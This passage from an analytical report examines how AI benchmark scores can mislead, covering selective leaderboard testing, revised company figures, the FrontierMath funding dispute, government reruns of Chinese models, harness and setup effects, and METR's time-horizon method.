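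A leaderboard based on votes is especially open to this kind of tuning. A blog post, *If the Benchmark Model Is Different, the Benchmark Is Lying* (2026), notes that tone, length, formatting and emoji can win votes without making a model more reliable or better at reasoning. A company's figures can mislead badly on one benchmark and still hold up on another. Meta's GPQA score for Maverick, for example, was within one standard error of the outside result in Epoch AI's comparison.

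Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that Chatbot Arena's rules encouraged such behaviour. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before releasing Llama 4, and that a handful of large companies could test many variants and disclose only the best result. Choosing the best of many raises a score even if all the variants are equally good, because each rating depends partly on which requests and voters a variant happens to get. The highest rating among 27 equally good variants will, on average, be about two standard errors too high.

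The leaderboard's operators replied that the paper contained factual errors and that they only published a score for the model a company released. They said they designed this rule to stop companies from reporting their highest test score. The rule deals well with luck if the released model receives enough new votes. It is a less convincing answer to tuning, because some variants really are better at pleasing voters and will keep that advantage after release. A company that tries 27 variants is more likely to find one of these than a company that tries two, and Arena's current policy still allows private tests of several variants.

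A company's own figures can change after it publishes them, as OpenAI's did when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Forlini compared archived copies of the announcement and found that Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, changed from 4.2% to 2% and then back to 4.2%. OpenAI's figure for Anthropic's rival model Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath's hardest tier fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%.

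The last swing, of nearly 10 percentage points, came from only four problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the hardest tier has 43 problems, two of them public. The three percentages match 36, 32 and 34 correct answers out of the remaining 41.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the scaffold and the run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Some changes favoured its rivals, raising the scores of two Anthropic models on a healthcare benchmark. But according to the announcement, each score was the highest at any effort setting. If several settings perform about equally well, the highest score will tend to be a lucky one, as with the 27 variants.

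Outsiders would have had trouble repeating some of the tests. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card gave barely any details about OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark, not even the number of test items.

OpenAI reported that Astra scored 99.99% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation. In the foundation's own test, Astra scored 99.9% with a particularly powerful harness and 63% with the standard one. The independent result closely matched OpenAI's only with the more powerful harness, so readers need to know both of the foundation's scores.

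### The FrontierMath funding dispute

Epoch AI built FrontierMath and later checked OpenAI's score on it, but OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems, and has access to the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50.

Readers didn't learn of the funding until the day OpenAI announced o3. Fortune (2025) reports that an Epoch AI contractor then complained on the forum LessWrong that mathematicians who contributed problems had not known about it either. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure.

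The dispute raised the question of whether access to the problems and solutions had inflated the 25%. A company with that access could train a model on them, or use them less directly, for example to decide which version of a model or which scaffold to keep. In a statement in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Besiroglu described a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not use the materials for training. OpenAI said it had not used them to guide o3's development at all.

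The holdout set offers a partial check on this, because a model that had benefited from OpenAI's access should do worse on the 50 problems OpenAI had not seen than on the other 250. But Epoch AI was still developing the set in January 2025, and its project lead said Epoch could not vouch for OpenAI's score until it had tested the model on those problems. The test is also weak because the set is small. For a model that solves about a quarter of the problems, a difference of less than about 13 percentage points between the two groups would not be statistically significant.

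The released model that scored 10% in April was different from the one tested earlier, it probably had less computation, and Epoch AI had updated the problems. Any of these could account for a large part of the drop, so the drop does not show that OpenAI had misused its access.

Besiroglu conceded that Epoch AI should have made transparency towards contributors a non-negotiable part of the contract. Epoch AI's page for the benchmark now discloses OpenAI's funding and its exclusive access to a subset, and refers readers to a conflict-of-interest statement. However, OpenAI kept its access, so other companies still compete on a benchmark for which one rival has many of the answers.

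### Choosing the comparison

A company can also make its model look better by choosing what to compare it with. When Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it compared the model with GPT-4 using scores that OpenAI had published a year earlier. By then OpenAI offered a better version, GPT-4 Turbo. Chan found that GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores.

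OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o compared scores obtained by different methods. OpenAI prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and reported a score of 88.7%. The rival models had answered without that prompt, and Claude 3 Opus had scored 86.8%. Under the same conditions as its rivals, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which cut its lead over Claude 3 Opus from 1.9 points to 0.4. OpenAI disclosed GPT-4o's method in a caption but did not make clear that the other models had worked without the prompt.

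Chan doesn't claim that either company meant to deceive. Testing rivals' models is difficult, particularly when those companies update them with little notice, and Anthropic added a footnote about higher GPT-4 scores. But an outsider who repeated the tests would have confirmed most of the published numbers and could still have misjudged how the models compared.

### Reruns by governments

Government institutes have the staff and computing power to repeat developers' tests. CAISI has done so for several Chinese open-weight models, which it runs on its own servers without going through the developer.

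CAISI (2026) reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond score for V4 Pro but judged the model much less favourably than DeepSeek had. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier, but CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

The disagreement comes largely from the choice of tests. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 and Opus 4.6 were as follows:

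| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91% | 90% | −1 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 72% | 74% | +2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 79% | 74% | −5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 92% | 97% | +5 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 95% | 96% | +1 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 94% | 96% | +2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 46% | 32% | −14 |
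| PortBench (software, private) | 60% | 44% | −16 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private) | 63% | 46% | −17 |

On the first six benchmarks the two models are within 5 points of each other, and DeepSeek V4 is ahead on four. On the last three, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's technical report, it trails by 14 to 17 points. (CAISI estimated DeepSeek's cybersecurity score from a subset of the problems.)

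One explanation is that DeepSeek's training data included public benchmarks or very similar material, which would raise its scores on those tests but not on PortBench, which CAISI built and kept private. Another is that the model is weaker at the skills the last three benchmarks test. The software results fit the first explanation a little better, since the gap is 5 points on a public benchmark and 16 on a private one, but the tasks in the two benchmarks are quite different. A fairer test would compare scores on public and private problems of the same kind.

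CAISI found a similar pattern with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI reports that it reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA Diamond and the mathematics test AIME 2026. Z.ai had also said that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But on PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% against 60.7% for Opus 4.8, and CAISI judged it significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6.

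Z.ai had published no results for cybersecurity, for resistance to attackers who try to take control of an agent, or for safeguards against misuse. In those areas there was nothing to repeat, and CAISI contributed entirely new tests. The British and American institutes did something similar in July 2026, when they jointly tested the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). (The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports both appeared after officials had reportedly told the American institute to stop publishing, so the order apparently didn't cover every assessment of a Chinese model.)

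But governments have interests of their own. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which announced CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek models in September 2025, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's conclusion that “American AI dominates”. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It notes that CAISI's results show a widening gap between American and Chinese models, while Artificial Analysis's index shows a fairly steady one.

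CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well. But it still chose the set, and reasonable choices can give quite different answers. Donahue estimated the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 6.8% with Artificial Analysis's index but 1.4% with a model fitted to third-party scores. Publishing more scores doesn't remove the problem. Moonshot reported 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, but scaling01 argues in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the choice of benchmarks still changes how far behind the model appears.

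These reruns are also weak evidence of how honestly American companies report their results. CAISI ran American models mainly for comparison, and in its reports it did not check their developers' claims in the same way.

### Errors that repeating a test can and cannot catch

Repeating a test is a good way to catch a score that belongs to a different version of the model, as with o3 and Llama 4. It can also expose a score that is wrong or that depends on a setup nobody else can reproduce. But outsiders can only repeat a test once they have access to the model, and by then the announcement has usually had its effect. Epoch AI's result for o3 came four months after OpenAI's.

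Agreement between two scores is weaker evidence than it looks, because evaluators often use the developer's figure to check their own work. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's scores to rule out errors in its own configuration. If the scores had disagreed, it would presumably have looked for a fault in its setup and tried again. It also used Z.ai's recommended settings and, for the mathematics benchmarks, a prompt that Z.ai supplied. Without that prompt, the scores were 5–10% lower. The two sets of results would therefore tend to agree even if these shared choices were unusually favourable.

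Repeating a test cannot detect contamination either, as SPAR acknowledges of its own matched pairs. New private questions can reveal it if they are similar enough to the public ones in kind and difficulty.

Repeating a company's reported tests does not show how its model performs on tests the company left out. Someone has to run those other tests, preferably chosen in advance. CAISI did this with DeepSeek's model, so it could confirm one of the company's scores and still disagree about how good the model was.

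If a benchmark contains errors, they can distort the scores of everyone who runs it. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Scores rose across the board, though the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Before the update, a developer and an outside evaluator could have reported the same score for a model, and that score would probably have been too low.

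## Why scores from different sources are hard to compare

Two accurate scores on the same benchmark can still mislead readers about which model is better. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), contains an example. CAIS tracks leading models on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 software problems. It ran every model with the same harness, Terminus-2, which gives the model only a command line, and compared its results with the developers' own.

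| Model | CAIS, common harness | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 57.7% |

Claude leads by 6.2 points in CAIS's runs, but GPT-5.4 leads by 4.3 points in the companies' figures. This reversal doesn't mean that either company misreported its score. When CAIS ran GPT-5.4 with Codex, OpenAI's harness, the score rose to 54.7%, closing more than half of the gap between CAIS's and OpenAI's scores for the model. Anthropic's figure for Claude was lower than CAIS's.

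Two scores are comparable if differences in how they were produced are too small to change the answer to the question at hand. This is a property of the pair, so two scores can be comparable even if each is dishonest. If two companies each inflated their scores by 5 points, for example, the scores would still rank the models correctly. When the question is which model is better, an unexplained difference of 3 points matters a lot if the models are nearly level, but hardly at all if one scores 20% and the other 80%.

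Different setups could therefore explain much of the disagreement that Reuel and colleagues found in 51.9% of their groups of scores. The same problem arises within a single document when a company copies a rival's score and prints it beside its own.

### Choices that move a score

Evaluators often leave out tasks that don't run reliably on their computers. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, but OpenAI used 477 of them for GPT-5, Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Epoch AI uses 484. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* estimates that leaving out the 16 problems Epoch AI doesn't use would lower GPT-5 mini's score on the official leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

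A new version of a benchmark can change it enough that old and new scores are not comparable. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, removed eight tasks and fixed 19. Under its current numbering scheme, a change in the first number means evaluators must run the models again, a change in the second means they need only regrade the old answers, and a change in the third means the old scores are still valid.

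**Prompt and answer format.** Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant on such a short test, and repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much. The required answer format can matter more for weak models. Epoch AI gives no credit for an answer that doesn't follow its format, and an older model, Yi-34B-Chat, scored 15% on a test where guessing would earn 25%.

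**Sampling.** Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, with two harnesses and two temperatures. With one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at its recommended temperature but 20.4% at temperature 0. Devstral-2 scored 63.5% and 63.8%. Setting every model to temperature 0 for the sake of fairness would have lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points and left Devstral-2's almost unchanged.

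Even with identical settings, the best and worst scores from ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to 0, which in theory makes a model's output repeatable, did not remove this variation.

A model's score depends on how many attempts it gets and how they are counted. With the other harness, DeepSWE-preview solved an average of 34.4% of the problems per attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. Any of these figures could be reported as the model's score on SWE-bench Verified.

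**Reasoning effort and harness.** Many models have a setting for how much they reason before answering. How much it matters can depend on the harness, as it did when the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The foundation's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The second harness, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

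| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Changing the reasoning effort setting moves Astra's score by 45 points with the standard harness and by about 3 with the adapter. Astra scores higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness at maximum effort.

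The harness also has a large effect on scores for more practical tasks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from public leaderboards. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code. On a 50-problem version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with one harness and 34% with another.

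Some reported effects are less certain. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing the harness moved GPT-4o's score on a customer-service benchmark by 27 points. But the test had only 15 tasks, so the difference came from four of them. Chance could account for about two.

According to Zhang and colleagues, adding one search tool raised scores on SWE-Bench Pro by about 2 points. A gain of that size could reverse the ranking of two models with close scores if only one had the tool.

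The way a harness presents its tools can also affect results. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, kept the tools the same but made models search for them instead of listing them all at the start. The score of the open model GPT-OSS-120B then fell from 18% to about 3% on web browser tasks, though its results varied widely between runs. On medical calculations, Qwen3.6-35B scored the same but used three times as many tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write.

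**Time, memory and token limits.** An agent that writes and runs programs can fail because its computer runs out of memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of computing resources. The model scored 6 points higher with no resource cap than with the strictest cap.

A little extra memory mainly prevented crashes on tasks the model would have failed anyway. With more than about three times the specified resources, the model could also solve tasks in ways that had been impossible before, such as by installing large software libraries. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps under 3 points unless the setups are documented and matched.

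Terminal-Bench 4.0 used Anthropic's method to set its limits and now allows eight hours per task, though frontier models rarely need the full eight hours. Output limits can also cut off answers, and Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes reached such a limit.

Epoch AI considers the choice of hosting company the largest source of variation in benchmark scores, especially for open models. On GPQA Diamond, the model GLM-4.6 scored around 80% through some hosts and below 40% through others, according to *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* in The Decoder. This gap overstates the problem for careful evaluators, because Epoch AI counted connection errors as wrong answers in this experiment. For scores on its own website, it normally reruns the test until the errors are gone.

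Even a developer's own service may offer several interfaces that produce different scores. The Chinese company MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between its own interface and a widely used standard one.

Scores also depend on who or what does the grading. When Snorkel AI (2026) replaced the single AI judge on its coding benchmark with a panel of two, scores fell by around 4% on average. Human graders can make a much bigger difference. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written code changes. Their acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the automated score, even after METR adjusted for the fact that they accepted only 68% of human-written changes the projects had already adopted.

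METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because the models had no chance to revise their code after feedback. The automated tests check whether the code works, while maintainers also care about its style and its effect on the rest of the project. A score based on the tests and one based on maintainers' judgments therefore measure different things, although both could appear under the name SWE-bench Verified.

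### Ten points on Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and got an average of 55%, plus or minus 3. It attributes the difference to evaluation settings, but adds that evaluators often don't report their prompt and temperature, which makes the exact cause hard to find.

That explanation is plausible but untested. Prompts used to affect scores more than they do for recent reasoning models, so the small differences with gpt-oss don't rule out the explanation. Still, ten points is a large gap for a multiple-choice test. It is more than three times the stated error, and none of the gaps in Epoch AI's comparison of eight other models reached 3 points.

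Each figure could be correct for the setup that produced it, or Anthropic could have reported an unusually good run. Someone with both sets of prompts and settings could test these explanations by changing one setting at a time, but the two published scores are not enough to distinguish between them.

### A model of evaluator effects

A simple equation helps to show which of these differences matter:

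score = model's ability + evaluator effect + interaction + noise

The evaluator effect is the amount by which an evaluator's setup raises or lowers every model's score. The interaction is the extra amount by which the setup raises or lowers a particular model's score. Noise is the variation between runs of the same model with the same setup. Wang and colleagues use this equation to study harnesses, one part of an evaluator's setup.

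The following numbers are invented. Model A has an ability of 60 and model B an ability of 55. Evaluator X's setup adds 4 points to every score, and evaluator Y's subtracts 2. In the last two columns, X's setup also adds 3 points to B's score and subtracts 3 from A's, while Y's does the reverse. None of the scores include noise.

| | Ability | X, no interaction | Y, no interaction | X, with interaction | Y, with interaction |
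|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 64 | 58 | 61 | 61 |
| Model B | 55 | 59 | 53 | 62 | 50 |
| A's lead | 5 | 5 | 5 | −1 | 11 |

Without an interaction, both evaluators correctly find that A leads by 5 points, because the evaluator effect cancels when the same evaluator scores both models. It doesn't cancel when the scores come from different evaluators, so someone who took A's score from Y and B's from X would compare 58 with 59 and wrongly conclude that B was slightly better.

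The interaction doesn't cancel even within one evaluator's results. X now puts B ahead by a point, and Y puts A ahead by 11.

Suppose only Y had run the test and got scores of 61 and 50. Those scores fit the abilities in the table, but they also fit abilities of 61 and 50 with no evaluator effect or interaction, or abilities of 71 and 60 with an evaluator effect of −10. Y couldn't learn which was right by repeating the test, because repeated runs reduce the noise but the evaluator effect and interaction stay the same in every run.

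Adding X's results shows that the evaluators' average scores differ by 6 points and that A's lead changes by 12 points. But if both setups lowered every model's score by another 10 points, neither difference would change. Ability in this equation is therefore best understood as a model's average score across some range of reasonable setups, and its value depends on which setups people include.

If an evaluator's effect on scores is the same for every model, it doesn't distort comparisons between models scored by that evaluator, but it can change whether a model crosses a fixed threshold. Suppose a company had promised extra safeguards for any model scoring above 60. It would add them for model A if it used evaluator X's score of 64, but not if it used evaluator Y's score of 58.

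More tasks don't solve the problem either. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimate how reliably agent benchmarks rank models. Reliability here runs from 0 to 1, and is the share of the relevant variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between models. For t tasks and h harnesses it is

R = M / (M + T/t + H/h + E/(t × h))

M is the variance due to lasting differences between models, T is the variance due to some models suiting particular tasks, H is the variance due to some models suiting particular harnesses, and E is the remaining variance. There is no term for the general effect of a harness, because that effect doesn't change the ranking. As the number of tasks grows, the terms with t shrink towards zero, but H/h stays the same.

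Hardy and colleagues applied this method to nearly 30,000 runs on nine benchmarks. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking fixed combinations of model and harness, but 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models themselves. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. The exact values are uncertain because each benchmark had results from only two or three harnesses.

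### How large the effects are in practice

Wang and colleagues ran five open models with five harnesses, three times each, on 107 medical tasks. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the harness for 12%, the interaction between model and harness for 12%, and differences between runs for 18%.

The harness matters more when the models are closer in ability. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan et al., 2026) tested ten models with seven harnesses on 274 office, software and other work tasks. Applying the same method to its published scores for the eight strongest models attributes about 31% of the variance to the model, 28% to the harness, and 41% to noise and the interaction between model and harness. Noise and interaction can't be separated because each model-harness pair attempted each task only once. About three-quarters of the harness share comes from one weak harness,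 Nanobot.

Some interactions between model and harness look too large to be noise. GLM-5.3 beat Kimi K3 by 8.7 points with Claude Code but lost to it by 3.4 points with Nanobot. No harness was best for all ten models.

Zhang and colleagues argue that differences between harnesses often matter at least as much as differences between models when comparing frontier models of similar ability on long tasks. Harness-Bench's figures roughly support this, but that support depends heavily on including Nanobot. Wang and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, but they tested smaller and less evenly matched models, so their results don't test the claim directly.

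### Many setups or one

When every developer tests its own model, each score reflects a different evaluator effect and a different interaction between evaluator and model. The interaction usually favours the developer, which knows its model well and may have trained it for its own harness. These advantages vary in size, so they don't cancel out when models are compared. In CAIS's tests, the Codex harness raised GPT-5.4's score by 4.2 points and raised the score of GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest version, by 14.7.

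Developers' setups are still useful for finding out the most a model can do. Epoch AI recommends a standard harness for comparing models and a leading product such as Claude Code for measuring their limits. Problems arise when people use scores that measure those limits to rank models.

Many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts. But Astra had used the Provider Adapter, while Sol had used the standard harness. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a huge improvement over Sol. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake. It would be easy to repeat because ARC Prize's results table lists 99.95% for GPT-6 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in the same column.

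A single evaluator avoids such mixtures by testing every model in the same way, but its results alone can't show whether the method puts some models at a disadvantage. For ARC-AGI-3, for example, the foundation chose a simple common interface to make the comparison fair, and for months the leading models scored very poorly. OpenAI looked into Sol's low score and reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

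OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result and would have had less reason to publish a setting that lowered its score. But the foundation later confirmed with Astra that the effect was real and very large. Repeating the standard test would not have revealed the effect, because every run had the same restriction.

The foundation still defends the standard harness, arguing that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes. That is a reasonable thing to test, but many people would have taken the score to measure general skill at unfamiliar games, which is broader. The foundation now plans to report results with both harnesses. A single evaluator can measure part of its own bias by varying its setup, if it knows what to vary.

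A common scale is also weak because one evaluator's decision can shift the whole scale. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the harness, computing environment and token limits for its SWE-bench Verified tests, and models' scores improved significantly. Epoch retested important models and now leaves older results out of its main chart. Without those steps, the higher scores would have looked like a sudden advance in AI.

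A gradual change would be harder to notice. If an evaluator kept the same harness for years while developers trained their models for different ones, the mismatch could lower scores more with each generation. The evaluator's chart would then understate progress, even though the evaluator had tested every model the same way.

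## METR's time horizon as the main measure of long tasks

METR does every part of the work behind its time-horizon chart. It chooses the tasks, times people on them, runs the models, fits the curves and publishes the results. The New York Times has called METR "the world's informal A.I. umpire", as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

Outsiders have recalculated METR's time horizons from its data in several ways. Their results broadly support METR's estimate of the pace of improvement, but the figure for any single model could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Recalculation can't show whether METR picked suitable tasks, and it can only partly account for errors in the figures for how long people take to do them.

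### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. According to METR's summary of the same name (2025), task length is a useful measure because AI agents often seem to have the skills for each step of a job but struggle to string many steps together.

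METR first collects tasks that a program can score. Version 1.1 of its suite has 228 tasks, ranging from questions that take a person about a second to projects that take more than 20 hours.

Software professionals then do the tasks while being timed, and a typical task gets about four attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt. If nobody tried a task or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates the time. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks have expert estimates of this kind.

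Next, METR runs each model on each task several times and records every run as a success or a failure. It then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% to near 0% as the tasks get longer:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and h and β are fitted to match the model's results as closely as possible. The value h is the 50% horizon, because p(t) is one half when t equals h. The value β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

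Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of a group of half-hour tasks and 20% of a group of eight-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. The curve becomes a straight line when both odds and time are on logarithmic scales, so the model reaches even odds halfway between the two groups on the logarithmic time scale, at two hours. This is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is half an hour, and β is 1.

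Suppose the model solved four of 20 long tasks. If it had solved three more, its 50% horizon would be 70% longer, at 3.4 hours.

METR's own calculation also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks. To estimate the uncertainty, METR redraws the families, tasks and attempts at random many times and repeats the fit each time. For Claude Opus 4.5, it reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In METR's list of the method's limitations, one of the original paper's main authors says they have no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

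According to the same list, a horizon is not the length of time a model can work alone, since models usually finish these tasks much faster than people do. People also can't hand over every task below the 50% horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's 80% horizon as just 27 minutes.

### Versions of the suite

Version 1.0, from March 2025, had 170 tasks. It showed the horizon of the leading models doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Version 1.1, from January 2026, had more tasks and new testing infrastructure, and increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

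METR didn't remeasure the oldest models, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, on the new suite. To compare the long-run trends, METR (2026) combined those models' old scores with the new scores of later models and got the same doubling time as before, 196 days.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem because the calculation reused the old scores and most of the old tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 155 tasks that appear in both versions, about 90% of the first suite, and warns that the two releases are not independent replications.

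Time horizons have grown faster with newer models. A METR author wrote that they had grown about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, or one doubling every three and a half months. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports a doubling time of about four months from a fit to the version 1.1 data. Doubling times of seven months and four months may therefore both be accurate reports of METR's results, for different periods.

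By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the best models could not complete. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that the tasks behind the original time horizon calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, and that METR needed to build longer ones. A METR employee wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that colleagues might struggle to create software tasks that could measure agents' true horizons through the end of the year.

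METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The upper bound is about 13 times the lower, or nearly four doublings. At one doubling every four months, METR could not tell whether Opus 4.6's horizon was typical of models from several months earlier or of models from the following year.

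Claude Mythos, in May, was the last point on the chart in that form, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. That figure has since become a practical ceiling. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents affect the software business, follows METR's rule of leaving models above 16 hours out of the fitted trend.

METR published its next update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence on abilities that could speed up AI research. The update's doubling time is 3.6 months, which would multiply horizons by about ten in a year, compared with eight for a doubling time of four months. The difference is small enough that the change of tasks could account for it.

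According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. It also added more open-ended tasks, some of which require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are hard to express as a time horizon, because a model that designs a useless evaluation in seconds has not shown that it can complete tasks of any particular length.

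The new long tasks also make the chart depend more on estimates. METR can time several human attempts at a two-hour task, but few people will spend weeks on a test, and some who start will fail.

### How much METR's choices matter

In 2025, the leading models' time horizons were mostly between one and four hours, and version 1.0 of METR's test had only 14 tasks of that length. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) complained that these few tasks had shaped a year of debate about AI, and argued that a developer could raise its score by training on cybersecurity contests. The Decoder misreported this criticism as saying that METR's whole test had only 14 samples.

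A few tasks can still have a large effect on a model's measured horizon. In a March 2026 research note on its modelling assumptions, METR recalculated horizons without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. For most models, the 50% horizon changed by 5–10%. For Opus 4.6, it fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of the five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had always failed.

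The newer model might have seen those problems in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR found this plausible because Opus 4.6 also did well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere, and it attributed the result to the noise that comes with few tasks. But it noted that using only private tasks would also have been reasonable. If METR had done so from the start, it would have reported a horizon of about seven hours instead of twelve.

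The note also explains an error that METR had fixed on 3 March. METR meant to choose the h and β that best fitted each model's results, but its software also included a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve a little too flat. A strong model succeeds on most of the tasks in the suite, so most of METR's data on it comes from tasks shorter than its horizon. A curve that fits high success rates on those tasks but can't fall steeply afterwards reaches 50% at too long a task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

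Even without the penalty, the logistic curve has an odd property. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there force the whole curve to flatten. METR tried changing Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. This imaginary model is strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon came out at 9 hours instead of 12. (Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.)

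METR's estimates of how other choices would affect the results are as follows:

| Change to the method | Effect |
|---|---|
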